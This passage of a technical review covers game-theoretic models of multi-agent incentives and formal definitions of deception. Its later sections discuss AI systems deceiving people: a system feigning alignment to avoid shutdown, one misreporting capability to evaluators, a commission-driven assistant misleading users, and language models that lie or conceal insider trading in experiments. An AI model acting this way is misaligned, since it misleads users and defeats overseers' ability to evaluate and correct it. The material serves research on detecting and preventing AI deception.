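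Suppose the firm hires half of all graduates and half of all non-graduates. An adviser talks a hard-working person out of going to university, and the firm then rejects them, so their payoff is 0. As a graduate, they would have got 4 with the job or −1 without it. If the firm tosses one coin and hires on heads whether or not the person has a degree, it would have rejected them anyway, so the advice left them 1 better off. If it instead hires graduates on heads and non-graduates on tails, it would have hired them as a graduate, so the advice left them 4 worse off. If it tosses separate coins for graduates and non-graduates, these two outcomes are equally likely. But the adviser's degree of blame for the rejection is 0 in all three cases, because the chance of rejection was one half with or without a degree.

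The effect of a decision also depends on which alternative it is compared with. Rejecting an applicant leaves them 5 worse off than hiring them would, but no worse off than ignoring their application would. Decisions in a causal game have no default value, although Hammond and colleagues note that a modeller can add one, such as "do nothing".

The definition of intention, also from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, separates an agent's aims from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an effect of its action if it would have had no reason to take that action had the effect been guaranteed anyway. When the first robot moves quickly, the second expects 5 from patrolling and 4 from not patrolling. If everything were guaranteed to end up in good repair, the second robot would get 6 by not patrolling, so it intends the repairs. If the first robot were guaranteed to be obstructed just as often anyway,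 the second would still get 5 from patrolling and 4 from not patrolling, so it doesn't intend the obstruction. The full definition also requires that the effect can occur and that the agent likes it at least as much as the action's other possible results.

### Building a game from a causal model

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) builds a concurrent game structure from a structural causal model that already has an equation for each agent's behaviour. A concurrent game structure is a graph of states in which the agents' joint moves determine the next state. Each move is an intervention that sets the agent's own variable, and agents act in an order that follows the causal graph.

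The example is a semi-autonomous car with three agents: a driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The driver brakes only if there is an obstacle and they are paying attention. The assistant brakes if the driver does or if the detector signals an obstacle. A collision occurs if there is an obstacle and neither the driver nor the assistant brakes. The driver and the detector move first and the assistant second, so the structure has 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 states.

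Suppose there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted. The detector signals, the assistant brakes and there is no collision. If the detector had sent no signal, or the assistant had not braked, the car would have crashed. The signal and the braking are therefore each a but-for cause of avoiding the collision.

Kerkhove and colleagues connect but-for causes to strategies. A group's actions are a but-for cause of a result exactly when the group is a minimal one that could have prevented the result while everyone else followed their equations. The printed theorem leaves out the word "minimal", which is needed. The detector and the assistant could cause a crash together, but their joint action is not a but-for cause because either could cause one alone. If the driver is paying attention, no single agent could cause a crash, and the minimal groups are the driver with the detector and the driver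 with the assistant.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) had already translated causal models into game trees, with a notion of responsibility that matches but-for causes. Kerkhove and colleagues also cover Halpern and Pearl's broader notion of an actual cause, which lets us hold some other facts fixed. Suppose two people throw stones at a bottle, and the first stone breaks it just before the second arrives. Neither throw is a but-for cause, since the other stone would have broken the bottle anyway. But if we hold fixed that the second stone hit nothing, the bottle would have survived without the first throw. The first throw is therefore an actual cause, and the second is not. In the corresponding game, which keeps this fact fixed, the first thrower alone could have saved the bottle.

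It is less clear whether actual causes are the right basis for responsibility. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that a player can be responsible in the but-for sense without being part of an actual cause. It favours treating players alike when they acted the same way on the same information, as the two throwers may have done.

Kerkhove and colleagues build structures without payoffs, although they say that one could add them. Agents outside the group follow their equations instead of responding to incentives, so there is no need to ask which equilibrium they would have played. This suits the car example, where the detector and the assistant run fixed programs. In the job-market game, one would have to supply an equation for the firm's hiring at the start. The model could then show what would have happened if a worker had secretly gone to university, but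 not how the firm would have changed its hiring if it had known that everybody would go.

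## Incentives that arise only between agents

In the river game, a factory that never faces an inspection gets a payoff of 2 from dumping. If a sensor shows the agency what the factory did, the factory treats its waste because the agency would respond to dumping. The factory cares about its choice both for its direct payoff and for how it affects the agency's response, but the second reason exists only because another agent reacts.

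In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) ask when an agent has reason to care about a decision. They identify four kinds of reason, which they call reasoning patterns, and associate each with a set of paths in the MAID.

### The four patterns

Suppose agent a makes decision D and agent b makes decision N. The table gives the graph conditions, based on the definitions and search procedures in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012). The last three patterns also require a directed path from D to N with no other decision on it, and a directed path from N to a's utility.

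| Pattern | Condition on the graph |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | A directed path runs from D to a's utility without passing through another agent's decision |
| Manipulation | A directed path runs from D to b's utility without passing through N |
| Signalling | A path leads backwards from D to a variable C and on to b's utility, and is open given what b knows apart from D and its effects. C also has an open path to a's utility |
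| Revealing or denying | A path leads forwards from D, passes through a collider and reaches b's utility, and is open given what b observes |

Longer paths may pass through further decisions, but only if those decisions have a pattern of their own. (The printed pseudocode for signalling starts the backward path at C instead of D. Taken literally, it would miss any C that has no parents.)

The gardener who decides whether to run a sprinkler has a direct effect, since nobody else's decision comes between the sprinkler and the grass.

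As an example of manipulation, suppose Anna wants her neighbour Ben to trim a hedge. She gets 4 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. A trimmed hedge is worth 2 to Ben, but he loses 3 by trimming it by hand or 1 by using Anna's electric trimmer, which she can lend him at no loss to herself. Ben trims the hedge only if she lends him the trimmer, so lending it raises her payoff by 4. Lending has no direct effect on her payoff and affects it only through Ben's choice.

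As an example of signalling, suppose a guide sees which of two mountain paths is open and points to one. A walker who can't see the paths then picks one, and both get a payoff of 1 if the walker gets through. The guide should point to the open path if the walker will follow the advice. A degree in the job-market game is also a signal, but a costly one.

An agent can also reveal or deny information that it doesn't have. Suppose a seller has never examined an old car and must decide whether to let the buyer's mechanic inspect it. A good car is worth 10 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing. The price is 6, and an unsold car is worth nothing to the seller. If half of such cars are good, a buyer without a report expects the car to be worth 5 on average and refuses to pay 6. With a report, the buyer purchases only good cars, so allowing the inspection raises the seller's expected payoff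 from 0 to 3. If four fifths are good, the buyer will pay 6 without a report, and allowing the inspection lowers the seller's expected payoff from 6 to 4.8. The report is the collider because it depends on both the seller's permission and the car's quality.

Agents a and b can be the same in this last pattern, which then describes an agent gathering information for its own later decision. Direct effects can also occur with a single agent. Manipulation and signalling require another agent who responds, unless an agent is passing information to its future self, who will have forgotten it.

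### The theorem and its assumption

A decision is motivated if, in at least one decision context, two options give the agent different expected payoffs. Pfeffer and Gal prove that if all agents use "well-distinguishing" policies, every motivated decision has at least one of the four patterns. Under such a policy, an agent doesn't vary its behaviour with information that makes no difference to its payoff. Every game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which all agents use well-distinguishing policies.

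If a pattern is present, the agent cares about the decision for some probabilities and payoffs, but not necessarily for the actual ones. For example, the guide has a signalling pattern but doesn't care where to point if the walker ignores the advice.

*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) uses a card game to show how much depends on the assumption. Players A and C see a card that is high, medium or low with equal probability. A reports a value to B, truthfully or not, and C picks one of the three values. B sees both choices and guesses the card. B gets 30 for a correct guess. A gets 10, 5 or 1 if B guesses high, medium or low, whatever the card is, and C gets 30 if C's choice differs from B's guess.

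A has no pattern. The card doesn't affect A's payoff, so A has no reason to tell B the truth about it, and B has no reason to listen. The simplified game has an equilibrium where every agent picks at random, with expected payoffs of 16/3 for A, 10 for B and 20 for C.

But the original game has another equilibrium. A always says "high", B always believes it, and C picks medium or low. B is right a third of the time, which is as good as any other guess. The payoffs are 10, 10 and 30, so A and C gain and B loses nothing. (The paper prints 17/3 for A in the first equilibrium and 20 for C in the second, neither of which follows from the game's rules.) A strictly prefers saying "high" despite having no pattern, because B responds to a message with no information. The theorem excludes this behaviour by assumption, and Antos and Pfeffer say it isn't clear whether people ignore irrelevant signals.

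### Finding the patterns

The algorithm in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* starts by assuming that every decision has a pattern, then checks each decision in turn. If it finds none of the four patterns, it replaces the decision with a chance variable that makes every option equally likely, and deletes the arrows into it. It then uses Milch and Koller's method to remove ignorable information. Either step can destroy patterns elsewhere, so the algorithm repeats both until nothing changes.

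Antos and Pfeffer prove that the order of the checks doesn't affect the result, and that every equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original one. The running time is at most proportional to D²N²E for D decisions, N variables and E arrows. If the card game has ten players like C, the full tree has 3¹³ leaves (about 1.6 million), while the simplified game needs only 11 trees with nine leaves each. This game suits the algorithm well, and the paper gives no estimate of the savings in typical games.

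The algorithm can also list all the patterns it finds. In one example, a principal offers a worker a price for each of two tasks. The worker has a reputation based on past performance and is of a good or bad type, which the principal can't see. The list includes the obvious reasons for choosing a price, such as paying more to encourage effort. It also includes a reason to make a moderate first offer, since a very high price would make both types work hard and reveal little about the worker's type. The algorithm finds only the paths, so people have to work out what reason each one represents.

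*Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extends the theorem to games where players have private information and may not share a common prior. It applies the theorem to an intelligence agency that may contain two traitors. Agents with manipulation, signalling or revealing patterns have more opportunity to mislead their superiors, and one can identify these agents without knowing exact payoffs. But these patterns are weak evidence of treachery, because loyal agents in the same positions have them too.

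### A test with human players

Antos and Pfeffer, in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games*, tested whether explaining the patterns helps people play. In each round, a principal could give coloured chips to an agent, who could spend chips to move towards a goal on a board. The principal wanted the agent to get close to the goal. Half the agents wanted this too, while the others wanted to keep their chips, and the principal didn't know which type the agent was. After each round, the same pair played again with 90% probability.

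Half of the 18 subjects could ask a computer about a particular move. It estimated how many points the move would bring directly, and how many through its effect on the other player or on the principal's beliefs, but didn't recommend a move. It assumed that players look only at the current round and choose better options more often, but not always.

After adjusting for roles, subjects with advice averaged 1.19 and those without it averaged 0.87, a 37% difference that was significant at the 1% level. The paper also describes this as a comparison between people who used the advice and people who didn't, which would be weaker evidence because careful players may be more likely to ask for it.

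The advice didn't make the group better off. Principals averaged 297.5 points when both players had it and 295 when neither did. Agents who wanted chips averaged 130 in both cases, while those who wanted to reach the goal averaged 20.5 when both players had advice and 60 when neither did. Subjects without advice also did worse against opponents who had it. At least some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from other players' losses, though with 18 subjects these averages are rough.

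### When knowing more is worse

A single agent can't lose from free information, because it can ignore the information and follow its old policy. This argument assumes that nothing else changes, but in a game, other agents may choose different policies because they know what information the agent has.

Suppose the car seller can also keep the car, and there is no mechanic. A good car is worth 7 to the seller, and a bad one is worth nothing. The price is still 6, and four fifths of cars are good. A seller who doesn't know the car's quality expects 5.6 from keeping it, so the seller offers it for sale. The buyer expects it to be worth 8 and accepts.

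If the seller knows the quality and the buyer is aware of this, the sale does not happen. The seller would rather keep a good car than sell it for 6, so the buyer concludes that any car on offer is bad.

| What the seller knows | Seller's expected payoff | Buyer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the quality | 6 | 2 |
| The quality, without the buyer realising | 6.8 | −1.2 |
| The quality, and the buyer is aware of this | 5.6 | 0 |

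(The uninformed seller's game also has an equilibrium without trade, but only if the buyer plans to refuse an offer worth accepting.)

The single-agent rule holds in the second row, where the buyer's policy stays the same. In the third row, the seller could still offer every car, and both sides would be better off if the buyer believed the seller would do so. But if the buyer accepted, the seller would want to hold back the good cars. A seller who could prove they had never examined the car would get the full 6.

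Seeing another agent's action can be harmful too. Suppose two bakeries choose how much to produce, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B expands | B stays small |
|---|---|---|
| A bakes the usual amount | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| A doubles its output | 1, 0 | 4, 1 |

If neither agent sees the other's choice, A does better producing the usual amount whatever B does, so B expands and both get 3. Now suppose B can see A's output before choosing, and A knows this. A doubles its output because B's best response is then to stay small, so A gets 4 and B's payoff falls from 3 to 1. The new arrow from A's decision to B's creates a manipulation pattern for A. B would get 3 again if it could commit to expanding whatever A did.

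### Single-agent criteria among several agents

Influence diagrams with one agent have similar graphical tests for incentives. An agent can benefit from observing a variable before a decision only if the variable has an open path to the utilities that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. It can benefit from controlling a variable only if a directed path runs from the variable to the agent's utility. It has a reason to influence a variable through a decision only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the agent's utility.

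These tests also apply to games if the other agents' policies are fixed, because their decisions then behave like chance variables. A path runs from Anna's decision through Ben's to her utility, so the third test correctly shows that she may want to influence him. The manipulation pattern also explains why he would respond. As with the reasoning patterns, an open path shows only that an incentive is possible.

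The tests are less reliable when other agents adapt. The car's quality passes the test for useful information, yet learning it leaves the seller 0.4 worse off if the buyer knows that the seller has learned it. Giving an agent information that fails the test can still add equilibria, as with the two friends who coordinate on a coin toss.

The test for control can fail completely. Suppose a resident downstream loses 1 whenever the factory dumps. The agency's utility variable has no outgoing arrows, so changing the agency's payoffs doesn't help the resident if policies are fixed. But the inspection subsidy reduces dumping if the agency and the factory both know about it when they choose their policies. This effect passes through their decision rules, so its path appears only in the mechanised game.

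The four patterns have a similar limit, because they compare an agent's options while holding the other policies fixed. For example, without a sensor, the factory and the agency move simultaneously, so the agency has no manipulation pattern. But the agency still gains if it can publicly commit to a rate of inspection.

### AI systems and their users

In an example from Fox and colleagues, a self-driving taxi offers Alice a price that depends on whether the taxi has met its quota. The price affects her payoff, and her choice affects the taxi's payoff, so the taxi has a manipulation pattern. It has no signalling pattern, because the quota doesn't affect her payoff once she knows the price.

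An assistant that gives advice has a different graph. Suppose an AI shopping assistant knows which of two equally likely laptops suits a user, and recommends one:

```
suitable laptop ───> recommendation ───> purchase ───> both utilities
suitable laptop ───> user's utility
suitable laptop ───> assistant's utility   (only in the first version)
```

In the first version, the assistant's reward depends on whether the user gets the suitable laptop, so it has a signalling pattern, like the mountain guide. In the second, it gets a commission whenever the user buys laptop 1, so it has no pattern, like player A in the card game. A user with a well-distinguishing policy would ignore its advice. But if the user trusts it, the assistant does best by always recommending laptop 1, which is the wrong one half the time. Finding no pattern therefore doesn't show that an assistant is harmless to people who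 believe it.

One example with two AI systems is the pair of warehouse robots that Hammond and colleagues use to illustrate blame. The first robot's speed has a direct effect on its own payoff. It also affects how often things break, which matters to the second robot, and the second robot's patrols can get in the first one's way. The first robot therefore has a manipulation pattern as well. If the second robot couldn't see how fast the first was moving, the manipulation pattern would disappear but the direct effect would remain.

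## Deception between agents

An agent that sends signals can use them to mislead. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Formally, a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
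3. S does not believe φ.

With Tom Everitt, they used the same definition later that year in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*.

### Belief and intention

"Belief" here describes how an agent acts. T believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. To check this, one compares T's behaviour with and without an arrow from φ to its decision. Philosophers call this acceptance, and Ward and colleagues argue that it is the relevant notion when agents want to influence what others do.

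The 2023 paper adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention (see the section on counterfactuals), which counts only the best possible outcome of a variable as intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a problem with this definition using a recommender system that earns a reward when users watch its videos. Its highest reward comes from users who happen to fall asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, the recommender intends only the views from sleeping users, which it can't cause.

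Their replacement compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. One picks a set of outcomes Y and a set W of settings (values of the background variables) in which to guarantee them. The agent intends those outcomes in those settings if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y guaranteed in W to be what it would be under π)

and no smaller choice of Y or W would do. Once the outcomes are guaranteed, the agent has no reason left to prefer π.

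### The war game

In the 2023 paper's main example, a signaller is strong with probability 9/10 and otherwise weak, and it knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target sees this action, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

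In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The table compares this signalling policy with an honest one, under which weak signallers retreat. The target's policy is the same in both cases.

| Signaller's policy | Signaller if strong | Signaller if weak | Signaller on average | Target on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
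| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |

If the target could observe the signaller's strength, it would attack if and only if the signaller were weak. In equilibrium it never attacks, so it acts as though the signaller is strong, a belief that is false when the signaller is weak.

The signaller gets 2.8 from honesty and 2.9 from always defending. If the target were certain to spare a weak signaller anyway, honesty would give 3, so the signaller intends to avoid an attack when it is weak. When it is strong, honesty would also prevent an attack, so avoiding one is no reason to prefer always defending.

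The signaller also doesn't believe that it is strong, because it defends whatever its strength. All three conditions hold when it is weak, so it deceives the target. (By the same test, a strong signaller has no belief about its strength either, even though it observes it.)

### Mistakes, side effects, misleading truths and concealment

An honest mistake is not deception. In an example from the 2023 paper, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time mistakenly calls a ball in when it was out. The player now falsely believes the ball was in, but so does the umpire, since they would have called it out if they had known it was out.

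This excuse covers only agents whose behaviour depends on what they observe. Suppose a weak signaller in the war game mistakenly thinks it is strong, but would have defended even if it had known it was weak. Under the definition, it has no belief about its strength, so it still deceives the target. One can defend that verdict because the signaller was ready to bluff, but most people would say the signaller was mistaken rather than deceptive.

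The intention condition excludes accidents and side effects. If a submarine truthfully reports where a minefield is, and noise in the signal sends another submarine into the mines, the sender didn't make the report in order to cause the wrong turn. A side effect can be unintended even if it is welcome. Suppose a woman goes out and leaves a light on for her dog, which also makes a burglar think somebody is home. The light lowers her utility by 3, the dog's comfort raises it by 4 and the burglar staying away raises it by 2, so leaving the light on yields 3. If the burglar were certain to stay away, switching it off would yield only 2, so she would still leave it on and doesn't intend to deter him. If the dog's comfort were worth only 2, leaving the light on would yield 1, and she would intend to deter the burglar because she would switch it off if he were certain to stay away.

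A true statement can deceive, because the definition doesn't depend on whether statements are true. Suppose a flat has never had a tenant, and the landlord truthfully tells viewers that no tenant has ever complained of damp. If the flat is damp, and the remark persuades someone to rent it who would have refused had they known, the landlord has deceived them.

Concealment can count as deception even if the deceiver doesn't know the truth. The car seller in the previous section, who has never examined the car, refuses an inspection because the buyer would reject a bad car. If the car is bad, the buyer falsely believes it is good, the seller intends the sale, and the seller's refusal doesn't depend on the car's quality. An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), deliberately counts agents as deceptive when they deny others information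 they don't have themselves.

That paper defines an incentive to deceive without using beliefs or intentions. S has such an incentive if it has reason to influence T's decision only while T can't observe some variable, and T would act differently if it could. In the paper's example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and a human overseer can shut it down. The system gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if it is shut down, plus 1 if it behaves according to its type and −1 otherwise. If the overseer shuts down any system that doesn't help humans, a system that always helps gets 10 on average, while one that acts according to its type gets 1. Because the 2022 definition doesn't require intention, it also covers systems that mislead people as a side effect.

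The 2023 definition has its own problem, which is that it can count a price cut as deception. For example, a shop might sell unlabelled boxes of eggs, nine in ten of which are organic. Organic eggs are worth 10 to a customer and ordinary ones nothing, so an unlabelled box is worth 9 on average. The customer refuses at a price of 9.5, as they would if they knew the eggs were ordinary, and buys at a price of 8, as they would if they knew the eggs were organic. If the shop charges 8 to get the sale and the box turns out to be ordinary, all three conditions hold, even though the shop has only cut its price and the customer thought all along that the eggs were 90% likely to be organic.

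A measure based on probabilities would avoid this result. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing notion of belief may be less precise than a continuous one. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models the listener's beliefs as probabilities that change with each message. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory based on regret that allows for degrees of deception.

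### Conditions on the graph

For an agent with one decision, Ward and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that intention has the same graphical test as the incentive to influence a variable, which the previous section described. With the target's policy held fixed, deception therefore requires a path

S's decision ───> T's decision ───> S's utility

The target must also be unable to observe φ. If it observes that φ is false, it already acts as it would with that observation, so it can't meet both parts of the definition of belief.

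The mountain guide from the previous section meets both conditions but does best by telling the truth, so these conditions show only where deception is possible.

### Training agents not to deceive

Intention requires a path through the target's decision, so a designer can try to remove that path during training. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed this method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for "delicate" parts of the environment, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as people's political beliefs. The agent maximises only the effect of its action that doesn't pass through the delicate variable. To do this, the designer computes the agent's reward with that variable set to the value it would have had under some default action.

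In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way yields a reward of 1 and the short way yields 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

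Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user, whose tastes drift towards whatever they see. Across 100 random seeds, path-specific objectives reduced this drift without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy. However, even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Their method also needs assumptions beyond experimental data, because experiments can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one time step.

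In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) applied path-specific objectives to deception and compared them with shielding. A shield starts with a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better one only if the new one passes a check for deception in every possible setting. They trained signallers in the war game and in a second game, where the target bets on a number from 0 to 2 that only the signaller can see. The signaller gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong one.

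| Training method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceives | Deceives |
| Path-specific objective | Learns the best honest policy | Doesn't deceive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Learns the best honest policy | Learns the best honest policy |

In the war game, cutting the path leaves the signaller with only the reward for the action that suits its strength, so weak signallers retreat. In the number game, the signaller can earn a reward only by influencing the target, so cutting the path removes its reasons both to lie and to tell the truth.

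The war game's payoffs also happen to favour honesty once the path is removed. If weak signallers preferred defending, a path-specific objective would train them to defend. This wouldn't count as deception, because they would no longer intend to mislead the target, but the target would be misled just as often.

Sahbane and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Both games last one step, the target's policy is fixed, and one can find the best policies without training. Checking every setting would probably be infeasible in larger games.

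### Early experiments with language models

In the summer of 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues applied the definition to language models in *Tall Tales at Different Scales*. They distinguished stated belief, which is a model's answer to a direct question, from revealed belief, which is what its choices imply. For example, a model that recommends a banana to someone who needs potassium reveals a belief that bananas contain more of it than apples. To test for accepted belief, they treated a passage in the prompt as the model's observation and changed it to see whether the answer changed.

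They used consistent beliefs as a sign of agency. The original GPT-3 gave consistent answers to fewer than 10% of paraphrased questions and did no better than chance in the choice scenarios. With step-by-step reasoning and similar techniques, GPT-4 exceeded 90% on both. These results were preliminary, covering ten questions and twelve propositions, and the models have long been superseded.

To study how lying might arise, Hofstätter and colleagues trained a model to judge answers, but reversed the correct labels for every question about fruit. They then trained other models to give answers that this judge would rate as true. Some learned to contradict the text they were given. When told that apples are low in potassium, a trained GPT-3.5 answered that they were high in it. When told the opposite, it answered that they were not a good source. The researchers count this as lying because the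 answer changed with the text. They found such examples in models as small as 1.3 billion parameters, though the evidence was anecdotal.

Whether the models were also deceptive depends on intention. The paper argues only informally that the models intended to have their answers rated as truthful, because training rewarded them for that rating. A proper test would check whether a model stops lying when a good rating is guaranteed. It is also unclear whom the models deceived, since the judge already accepted the false answers and the models were exploiting its existing errors.

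In a 2024 paper on intention, Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by guaranteeing outcomes in its prompt. When told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple". Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". They also prove that this behavioural test agrees with the original definition of intention if the agent's policy is optimal under every intervention and the agent changes policy only for a strict gain.

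### Whether language models have beliefs

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Hofstätter and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a model that insisted bananas were green. It avoided recommending a banana to a child who liked yellow, but chose one to add yellow to a still life.

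One can reply that the definition concerns behaviour, so it needs no inner belief. This reply works if behaviour is stable across situations, and the consistency results suggest that larger models behaved more stably. But if a model gives the same answer whatever it observes, its accepted belief is undefined.

Asking a model about an earlier choice can't show that it had made one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text and so the same internal state at that point, yet later answers about the choice were spread over all ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models later gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Shkolnikov makes the same objection to *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which defines deception by both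 intention and belief, and infers the belief behind an answer from a later, simpler question.

Other researchers avoid making assumptions about what a model believes. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), for example, cites the definition by Ward and colleagues but measures only misleading behaviour. This makes measurement easier, but it doesn't distinguish lying from an honest mistake.

### Whether behaviour reveals intention

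Ward and colleagues accept that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions. One difficulty is that a single output does not reveal an agent's full policy. In Shkolnikov's tests, random sampling of words sometimes produced a false answer even though the model gave the true one a higher probability. This is a problem for experiments more than for the definition of deception, since a policy in a causal game is a table of probabilities.

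Shkolnikov also tested whether models respond to the opportunity to mislead. The models played the role of a trading system that had used inside information, and had to say whether they had received any. They favoured concealment more when their manager didn't already know the answer, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This comparison resembles the 2022 definition, which depends on whether an incentive disappears once the target can observe the truth. The effect was much larger for positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than for negatively framed ones (8 and 1).

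But it is unclear whose objective this behaviour served. Telling the models to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains, though this comparison was exploratory. In another test, giving the models an objective and a motive to conceal had much less effect than also telling them how to conceal, which added 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov argues that no experiment has yet shown a deceptive objective that originated in a model.

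The definition of deception doesn't require an agent to have chosen its own objective. A salesperson who lies for a commission deceives the customer, even though the employer chose the incentive. The origin of the objective matters more for predicting whether a model will deceive people under a different prompt.

### Whose causal graph?

To infer an intention, an observer must guarantee the same outcome that the agent cares about, so both need to divide the world into the same variables. In an example from Ward and colleagues where this may fail, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives.

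GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with explosives until the user named one. Or it may have understood them already but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named the explosive. A further intervention could help distinguish these cases from deception by having the user name the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 also refuses then, the refusal is no evidence that it intended to teach the user. Such checks can expose a particular error in the graph but can't rule out others.

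### Adversarial causal deception scenarios

*Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, presented by Fritzen, Forney and colleagues at a 2026 symposium, treats deception as a planning problem and doesn't use the definition above. Its example is Mafia, a party game in which players with secret roles vote to eliminate one another. A player can change how others vote by claiming to be the Detective, even though the claim doesn't change the player's role.

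In an adversarial causal decision network, each agent has its own goals and its own lists of variables that it can investigate, change or misrepresent. Changing a variable is an ordinary intervention. Misrepresenting a variable leaves its actual value unchanged, but other agents who investigate it see the false value. A causal game could represent this with a separate variable for the reported value.

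An agent chooses a move by searching a tree of possible move sequences while tracking what each agent has seen. It assumes that its opponents maximise their own expected utility, which doesn't necessarily minimise the searching agent's.

Fritzen and colleagues report no experiments. They illustrate the network with two variables and two opponents, and leave even a simplified version of Mafia to future work. The tree grows exponentially with the number of turns. Six possible moves per turn give about 60 million sequences after ten turns, so they suggest limiting how far ahead the agent looks.

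The paper also gives no rule for how much an agent should discount what it sees when it suspects a lie. In the war game, nine signallers in ten are strong, so the target can reasonably spare everyone who defends. If only four in ten were strong and every signaller defended, the target would do better to attack, and bluffing would no longer work.

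## Agents with different beliefs about the game

In a standard MAID, every agent knows the true game, knows that the others know it, and so on. The firm in the section on mechanised games was a slight exception, because it misjudged how many workers were hard-working. Agents can also disagree about what kind of game they are in.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives the example of an AI system under evaluation. The system has high capability with probability 1/10 and low capability otherwise. It knows its own capability and reports "high" or "low", truthfully or not. A human evaluator then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets a utility of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not.

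The human is testing for honesty and can see the system's true capability. Deploying an honest system gives the human 1, deploying a dishonest one gives −5, and not deploying gives 0. But the system thinks this is a test for dangerous capabilities. It believes the human sees only the report, and gets 1 for deploying a low-capability system and −5 for deploying a high-capability one. It also thinks the human shares these beliefs, while the human knows exactly what the system believes.

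If both agents knew the true game, the human would deploy only honest systems, the system would be honest, and both would get 1. A MAID of the true game can't explain why the system might lie, and a MAID of the capability test can't explain how the human responds. ("Belief" here means the probabilities an agent assigns, not the behavioural notion from the definition of deception.)

### Types and the common prior

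The usual way to model uncertainty about the game comes from John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s. The modeller adds a chance variable for each agent's "type", which covers its private information and its beliefs about the others. Each agent observes only its own type.

Suppose 30% of evaluations test honesty and 70% test capability. Everyone knows these proportions, but only the human knows which test is under way. An ordinary MAID can represent this with extra chance variables for the test's purpose and what the human sees. In one equilibrium, the human deploys honest systems in honesty tests and systems that report "low" in capability tests. A high-capability system therefore lies, because it has a 70% chance of deployment if it lies and a 30% chance if it tells the truth.

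This works because both agents start from the same proportions and differ only in what they have observed since. Formally, there must be a common prior p over the possible situations such that, for every agent i and situation S′,

p(S′) = sum over S of p(S) · Pᵢ(S′ | S)

where Pᵢ(S′ | S) is the probability that agent i assigns to S′ when the actual situation is S.

In the original example, the system is certain that the capability test is under way, whichever test is actually taking place. The formula therefore gives the honesty test a prior probability of 0, even though the honesty test is the one taking place. Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that no common prior exists. Strictly, a prior p that puts all its weight on the capability test satisfies their printed condition. The condition therefore also needs to require that the actual situation has positive probability.

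The problem can arise even when neither agent is certain. If two agents have seen the same evidence, but one assigns probability 1/2 to an honesty test and the other assigns 1/4, no single prior fits both.

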